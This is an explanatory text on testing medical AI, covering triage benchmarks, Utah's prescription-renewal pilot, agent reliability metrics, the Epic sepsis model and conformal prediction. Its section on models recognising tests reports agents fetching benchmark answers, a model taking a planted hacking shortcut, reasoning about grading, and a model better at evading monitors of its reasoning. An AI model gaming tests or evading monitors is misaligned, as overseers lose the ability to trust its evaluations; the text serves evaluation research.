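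HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, some between a model and a layperson and others between a model and a health professional. Each ends with a message that the tested model must answer. A group of 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote marking criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. A criterion carries up to 10 points if it describes something a good answer should contain, and down to −10 if it describes something harmful. Another language model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

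points earned / total of the positive points available

and the benchmark result is the average over all the conversations.

In an invented example, a user describes a parent's sudden weakness on one side. The doctors award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 7 for explaining that this may be a stroke, 5 for asking when it started and 3 for plain language. An answer that omits only the advice to call an ambulance earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original paper, also averaged 60%. GPT-4o, from the previous year, scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, o3 scored 32%, and OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5 in August 2025.

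A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model is right six times in ten, and a rise from 32% to 60% doesn't show how many dangerous answers remain. The mean error of the helicopter weight estimator had the same weakness. To define an envelope, testers would have to separate out the criteria whose violation could kill someone and report how often a model fails each of them. HealthBench's raw data are suited to this because emergency referral is one of its themes, but developers still quote the average.

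HealthBench also grades a single reply in a prewritten conversation. The script includes certain facts from the user, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a real user would have mentioned them, understood the reply or acted on it.

### Good models, poor results

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that missing step at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), they gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

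When given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the transcripts, many participants left out important symptoms in their first message, as people do when they don't know which symptoms matter. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and participants didn't reliably pick the right one. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

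The three models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions. That is a reason to repeat the experiment with them rather than rely on benchmark scores. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results were a poor guide to how the people would do. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS were a similarly poor guide to how real crews would respond.

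### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI figures of about 40 million daily users seeking health advice. Within weeks, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of the product, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the first independent one.

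The researchers wrote 60 scenarios in 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 variations, producing 960 responses. Three doctors independently sorted the cases into four levels of urgency, from non-urgent to emergency. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot did well with the two middle levels but rated 52% of the true emergencies too low and 65% of the non-urgent cases too high.

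The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. It missed others, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and approaching respiratory failure, and advised these patients to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. NDTV also reports that the chatbot's mental health crisis alerts appeared inconsistently in scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

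The 52% applies to the mix of cases the researchers chose, just as Wiesbrock's testers chose their mix of cats and dogs. Real emergencies include many obvious strokes and allergic reactions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health fails people with emergencies. The 960 responses also weren't independent trials. If a quarter of the scenarios were emergencies, there were 15 different ones, each in 16 versions. The figure is also specific to the model that was running in early 2026, and a later one would need its own test. Even so, anyone claiming that ChatGPT Health is safe for deciding who needs an ambulance would first have to explain the ketoacidosis cases.

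Overestimating urgency also causes harm. Sending every user to hospital would eliminate missed emergencies, but it would crowd emergency departments and teach users to ignore the advice. This chatbot both missed emergencies and overestimated the urgency of other cases, so making it more cautious would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Reducing both requires distinguishing emergencies from less urgent cases more accurately.

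### An envelope for prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. Patients type to the system, which asks them questions and decides whether to renew. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

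The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded injections.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with records of dispensed prescriptions held by Surescripts, a health information network. It then asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. The system sends the request to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complicated or a newer prescription has a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor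 at any point.

For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

| Part of the claim | IDx-DR | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Adults with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, one camera | Existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, with no change of treatment |
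| What counts as a failure | The result differs from the reading centre's grade | No single definition; doctors judge whether each decision was appropriate |
| Maximum failure rate | Goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | None |
| Statistical confidence | 97.5%, one-sided, against lower bars of 75% and 77.5% | None |
| Check that detects leaving the conditions | Image-quality software and staff questions | Checks of identity, label and pharmacy records; rules for spotting difficult cases |
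| Action on leaving | Retest or refer | A doctor takes over |
| Version tested | Locked before the trial | The company may keep improving it |

The pilot is a serious attempt at the first row. A system that only renews listed drugs is far easier to test than one that answers any medical question. The middle rows are nearly empty. The agreement names benchmarks for each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often it approves a request, but it sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Officials will have to decide what that means when they see the data.

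Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinicians chose compatible treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, because urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the doctor first prescribed the drug.

### Results and objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, which is a good argument for the safety of only the first phase, not the later ones.

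Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. One or the other doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

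The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The review method also favored a high figure, because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned got a second review, in which they could still pass and count toward the 97%. State officials told the board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That is reassuring for routine requests, but it is weaker evidence of how the AI handles the rare request that a doctor ought to refuse.

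Suppose one request in 50 is of that kind. The first 250 patients would include about five such requests, and catching all five would still be consistent with a miss rate of 45%. The 1,250 patients in the first two phases would include about 25, and catching all of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of 11%. The first 250 patients also average little more than one per drug on the list.

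The reviewers judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered from the patient and the pharmacy record, so both would miss a problem that was missing from those sources. For example, if a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and the patient doesn't know, neither the AI nor the doctor reading its notes will find out.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines this problem. It accepts that a full medical record matters most for chronic diseases, the kind the pilot treats. The state still decided against requiring one, partly because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum itself gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of what a full record would add. The exclusion therefore seems too narrow to support the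 state's argument.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes a stronger argument when it compares the pilot with existing practice. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on their own records, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the pilot keeps people on drugs they need, it could save lives even if it makes some errors. About three months into the pilot, however, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefit yet. The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents.

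The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, rather than make a record mandatory. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and tightening the rules for several other drugs. For example, patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. The office proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns.

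Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it has been passing to doctors. That would make the system more useful, but it would also change which requests the AI decides and which it hands over, so the agreement figures from the first five months would no longer describe the system in use. An FDA-style change control plan would specify in advance how many reviewed cases the tuned version needs and which errors would stop its release.

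The two companies also began with different positions on who pays for a mistake. IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract for the device's diagnoses, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made in the pilot.

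## How consistent and well calibrated AI agents are under test

Most tests of medical AI count how often a system is right. Anyone who lets a model act unattended also needs to know whether it would handle the same case the same way again, and whether it is less confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure both in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. The agents tested answered research questions and changed airline bookings. Mistakes in these tasks are unlikely to be fatal, but the same measures would suit an agent that renews prescriptions.

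### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The researchers drew four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An average score can hide all four. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same fifth while the other may fail on any task. A hospital could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but couldn't do this with the second.

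To measure consistency, testers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. The task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score only 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes on each run, their order, and the time and money it spends.

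Consistency matters because benchmarks sometimes count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run will succeed at least once in five runs 99.97% of the time, but in all five only 33% of the time.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9.

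The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that could do:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation on 1% of them. For life-or-death uses, testers would have to report grave violations separately.

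### Three measures of confidence

Predictability depends on the confidence that an agent states. To find the calibration error, testers group cases with similar confidence, compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and weight the gaps by the size of the group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. Suppose an agent is right on 60 of the 100 cases where it reports 90% confidence, and on 50 of the 100 where it reports 50%. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15.

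Discrimination is the ability to separate successes from failures. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If a tester picks one success and one failure at random, the AUROC is the chance that the agent gave the success the higher confidence. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The forecaster who gives the same 30% chance of rain every morning scores 0.5 despite perfect calibration, since a tie normally counts as half. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which would put this forecaster at 0.)

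The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence scores 0.9025, and a right one scores 0.0025. Exaggerating its confidence worsens an agent's average score. If its true chance of being right is 50%, it averages 0.25 by stating 50% and 0.4525 by stating 95%. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better on all their scales.

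### Twenty emergencies in a thousand cases

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be dangerously overconfident in emergencies. Suppose a medical model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 cases and is right on 950 of them. Its calibration error is zero, even if the 1,000 cases include 20 emergencies and it is right on only 10 of those.

| Cases | Number | Right answers expected at 95% | Actual right answers | Accuracy |
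|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 20 | 19 | 10 | 50% |
| All others | 980 | 931 | 940 | 95.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 95% |

The model gets nine fewer emergencies right than its confidence implies and nine more of the other cases, so the two errors cancel in the overall calibration figure. On the emergencies, the calibration error is 0.45. The Brier score is 0.0475 over all the cases and 0.4525 on the emergencies. If a hospital let the model act alone whenever its confidence exceeded 90%, the model would act on every emergency and get half of them wrong. No other threshold would help, because the model's confidence is the same on every case. Even an abstention threshold with a statistical guarantee may limit only the average error over all the cases the model accepts.

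Developers should therefore report calibration separately for each dangerous subgroup, along with the number of cases in it. Twenty emergencies are enough to expose a failure this large, since a model whose true accuracy was 95% would get ten or more of them wrong about once in 90 million such tests. But if the model had been right on 19, as its confidence implied, its true accuracy could still be as low as 75%, so a good result on so few cases isn't very reassuring. Measuring an accuracy of about 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 emergencies. At two emergencies per hundred cases, testers would have to collect about 23,000 cases.

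Grouping cases by final diagnosis exposes the danger, but a runtime monitor can't use those groups because doctors may learn only afterwards that a case was an emergency. The monitor has to rely on what is known when the patient arrives, such as chest pain in someone over 50, so the developer also needs calibration figures for groups defined that way.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort measurements of calibration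 as well as accuracy, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

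Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton HAL's online leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages scores over the two benchmarks. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is 1 minus the Brier score.

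| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. A consistent agent can still be inaccurate, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, which got 12.9% of answers right, shares the top score for consistent outcomes.

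Most agents handled broken tools and altered formats well. Rewording caused more problems, and robustness scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. This would matter a great deal in medicine, where patients often describe the same symptom in different words.

The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. But the sample is tiny by the standards of the industries that inspired the measures. By the formula behind the 3/n rule, an agent that broke no rule on 26 tasks could still break one on 11% of tasks. Each task was run five times, but those 130 runs are not independent trials.

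### How much of the gap is real

The contrast between accuracy and reliability is partly due to how the scores work. Robustness was already near its maximum for the weakest agent, so it had little room to rise. Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the two agents in the table, but the difference in predictability may have little to do with how well each agent can tell when it will fail. If an agent always stated 90% confidence and its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 80%, its predictability score would rise from 0.32 to 0.83 and its calibration score from 0.27 to 0.90. It would be no better at telling when it would fail, so its AUROC would stay at 0.5.

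The two agents in the table fit that pattern fairly well, since the more accurate one has much better calibration and slightly worse discrimination. Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Good calibration and good discrimination can occur together, as in the top agent on the leaderboard, which has an accuracy of 74.6% and scored 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination. Even so, an AUROC of 0.75 means that, given a randomly chosen success and failure, the agent is more confident in the failure about one time in four.

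Two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are, so reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for a model so capable that it never fails. They argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works on its own.

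Four of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were added after the study's first version, which covered models released up to January 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on GAIA. The leaderboard has no results for later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

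None of these scores measures how often an agent fails in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, when the mix of tasks matches what its users send. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh conversation, so it does not cover an agent whose earlier actions affect its later ones.

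### Whether models can predict their own failures

The agents in the Princeton study rated their confidence after finishing, but in a dangerous task a model needs to recognise before it acts that it will fail, while there is still time to call a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in six small open models. Before answering a maths or science question, each model had to choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. The researchers also had each model attempt every question five times to see which ones it could solve. Without special training, the models overestimated themselves, and changing the instructions did not fix this.

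Training helped, but the method mattered. In the simplest form of supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to reproduce the correct choice for each question. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning, made a choice, and received a reward of +1 for a correct choice or −1 for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues scored the choices with macro-F1, a measure that gives solving and delegating equal weight and equals 1 when every choice is correct. For Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion adjustable numbers, reinforcement learning raised macro-F1 on maths from 0.51 to 0.80 without harming its problem-solving.

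The simplest fine-tuning left the same model with only 13% of its original maths performance. Averaged over the six models, this method preserved 34% of performance in maths and 20% in science. On science questions, Qwen3-4B's choices increasingly matched what it could solve before training, even as its ability to solve them declined. A developer who trains a model to judge itself therefore has to remeasure both its judgement and its ability.

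Another form of fine-tuning, which trained Qwen3-4B on a stronger model's explanations, produced an error much like good calibration with poor discrimination. The model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices about individual questions were correct, so it would have done better by attempting every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were correct.

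That still leaves about one wrong choice in eight. The standard was also lenient, because a maths question counted as solvable if any of the five attempts succeeded, while treating a patient usually allows only one attempt. The gains in science were smaller, and for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, two kinds of fine-tuning scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning. Leading models are far larger than these and may respond differently.

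According to Princeton HAL's *Insights*, OpenAI claims that models keep inventing answers because evaluations reward guessing, and that GPT-5 is better calibrated. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with only a 10% chance of being right still does better on average by guessing. Scoring answers by the Brier rule would remove that incentive, because the model would do best by stating 10% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained recent models to be better calibrated, but cannot confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

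### When a model recognises the test

A language model may infer from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a wing on a test rig bends as it would in flight under the same load. The Princeton group found a simple version of this problem when they audited their own experiment. The folder names for some GAIA files included the name of the benchmark, and agents often went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers removed the name and blocked the sites. In a safety test, a greater worry than cheating is that a model will behave better than it would in use.

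Developers now look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's safety tests, uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or rewarded. In one test, OpenAI planted an illegitimate shortcut in a set of difficult hacking problems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the shortcut most of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded in about half of the runs, so the improvement may be less clear than it looks.

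Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Forkast reported. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Those scores are hard to interpret because a model that behaved worse in use could get the same scores if it recognised more of the tests.

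A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. Testers could check by giving it the same tasks with and without signs of a test, but they would have to know which signs it uses. Until they do, test awareness weakens the statistical support for an envelope claim. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, which would normally put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If its reasoning mentions a test in 41% of them, excluding those leaves about 1,770 trials, and the bound rises to 1.7 in 1,000. Even that is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Transformer noted that GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did. If the model recognised every trial as a test, the clean record would put no limit on its failure rate in use.

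Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the final reply, and used software to label the results. These conversations contain fewer artificial clues than an invented scenario. OpenAI warns that users' requests change over time, so the estimate can go out of date. The method also tests only one reply, in a conversation that the older model shaped. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also included simulations of the company's internal use. When an agent acts through tools, testers have to imitate the tools too, and the model may notice the imitation.

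Monitors can also watch a model's actions instead of its written reasoning. Forkast reported that developers are moving toward this approach, and that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor by its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring actions works best when a harmful action can be spotted in time to stop it. A monitor can block an agent from deleting a file, but wrong medical advice may look the same as correct advice until the patient gets worse.

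A hospital could test advice of that kind by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the model's ordinary work and counting its errors on them. The model would be less likely to treat those cases differently, provided staff removed clues such as old dates and discontinued drugs. The hospital would also have to keep the model's answers to the old cases out of current patients' records.

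## Guarantees when conditions change

Tests measure a model's accuracy and calibration on the cases that the testers used. A hospital needs to know how the model will perform on its own patients, who may differ from those cases and will change over time. A sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals installed performed much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Mathematicians have several ways to bound a model's error under new conditions, but each depends on an assumption that a hospital may not be able to check.

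### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the scores distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5.

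*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. It flagged only 183 of the patients it could have helped most, those whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

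Two of Epic's choices explain much of the gap, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. The patients at Michigan may also have differed, but the larger problem was that Epic's definition of success did not match what a hospital needs from an alarm.

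The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alarms there to distribution shift, because fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

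### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can train further on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after they installed it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Even so, at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

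The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%. The threshold needed to catch 60% also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

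Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested its locally trained copy before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients for almost six months, but clinicians did not see the scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The model probably did better on the full group because two-thirds of it were emergency patients who were never admitted, and most of them were easy to rule out.

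Silent testing and local training help, but many hospitals do neither. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model.

### A bound on error in new conditions

A hospital can run a silent test only after the model arrives, and the result describes the months of the test. It would be better to have a proof in advance that the error will stay below some limit. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

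new error ≤ old error + distance + λ

The distance term measures how different the old and new cases look to classifiers of the kind in use. Any two such classifiers disagree at some rate on the old cases and at some rate on the new ones. The distance is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs. Calculating the rates doesn't require knowing which classifier is right, so a hospital can estimate the distance from patient records that don't include diagnoses.

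The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. Measuring it requires correct answers for the new cases, so a hospital without diagnoses for those cases would not know λ. If the old error is 5%, the distance 4% and λ 2%, the new error can be at most 11%.

COVID-19 shows why λ can't be ignored. Suppose patients arrived with exactly the same mix of fevers and blood counts as before, but a fever that used to mean sepsis now usually meant the virus. The distance would be zero, but λ would be large because no single rule could be right both before and after the change. The hospital would find this out only by diagnosing patients.

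The bound is also too loose for strict targets. Guaranteeing fewer than one error in 1,000 requires the three terms to sum to less than 0.001. Measuring even one disagreement rate near 50% to that precision takes about a million cases. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what can't be learned from unlabelled data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids measuring a distance by assuming that there isn't one. It adds a guarantee to any model that gives probabilities, such as one that lists possible causes of chest pain. A hospital that wants 90% reliability would take these steps:

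1. Collect 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the developer did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each patient a "surprise" score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a surprise of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 15%.

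If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the list will include the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. The new patient's surprise score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the 90th calibration score. The guarantee holds however good the model is, but a bad model produces long lists. For 99.9% reliability, the hospital would need at least 999 calibration patients. With fewer, the list would have to contain every diagnosis.

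The argument holds only if the cases are "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling the old and new patients together would not change the probabilities. A pandemic, a new scanner or a change in who comes to the hospital can break this assumption.

The 90% applies to all patients taken together, so it may not hold for those whose list has only one diagnosis. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 might get a list of two diagnoses that includes the right one, while 100 get a single diagnosis that is wrong. The lists would be right for 90% of patients, but a model allowed to act alone whenever it listed one diagnosis would be wrong in all 100 of those cases.

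### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control deals with that problem by limiting the error among the cases a model accepts. In the version that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests, the developer ranks the calibration cases by the model's confidence and begins with a very strict threshold, so that the model answers only its most confident cases. The developer then calculates

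measured error + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of accepted calibration cases and δ is the permitted chance that the certificate is wrong. If the total is below the target, the developer tries a slightly looser threshold. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Stopping there prevents the developer from trying 200 thresholds and picking one that passed by luck.

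With 1,000 accepted cases, a measured error of 6% and δ set to 10%, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points. The total is 9.9%, just within a target of 10%. With 800 accepted cases and the same measured error, the total would exceed the target.

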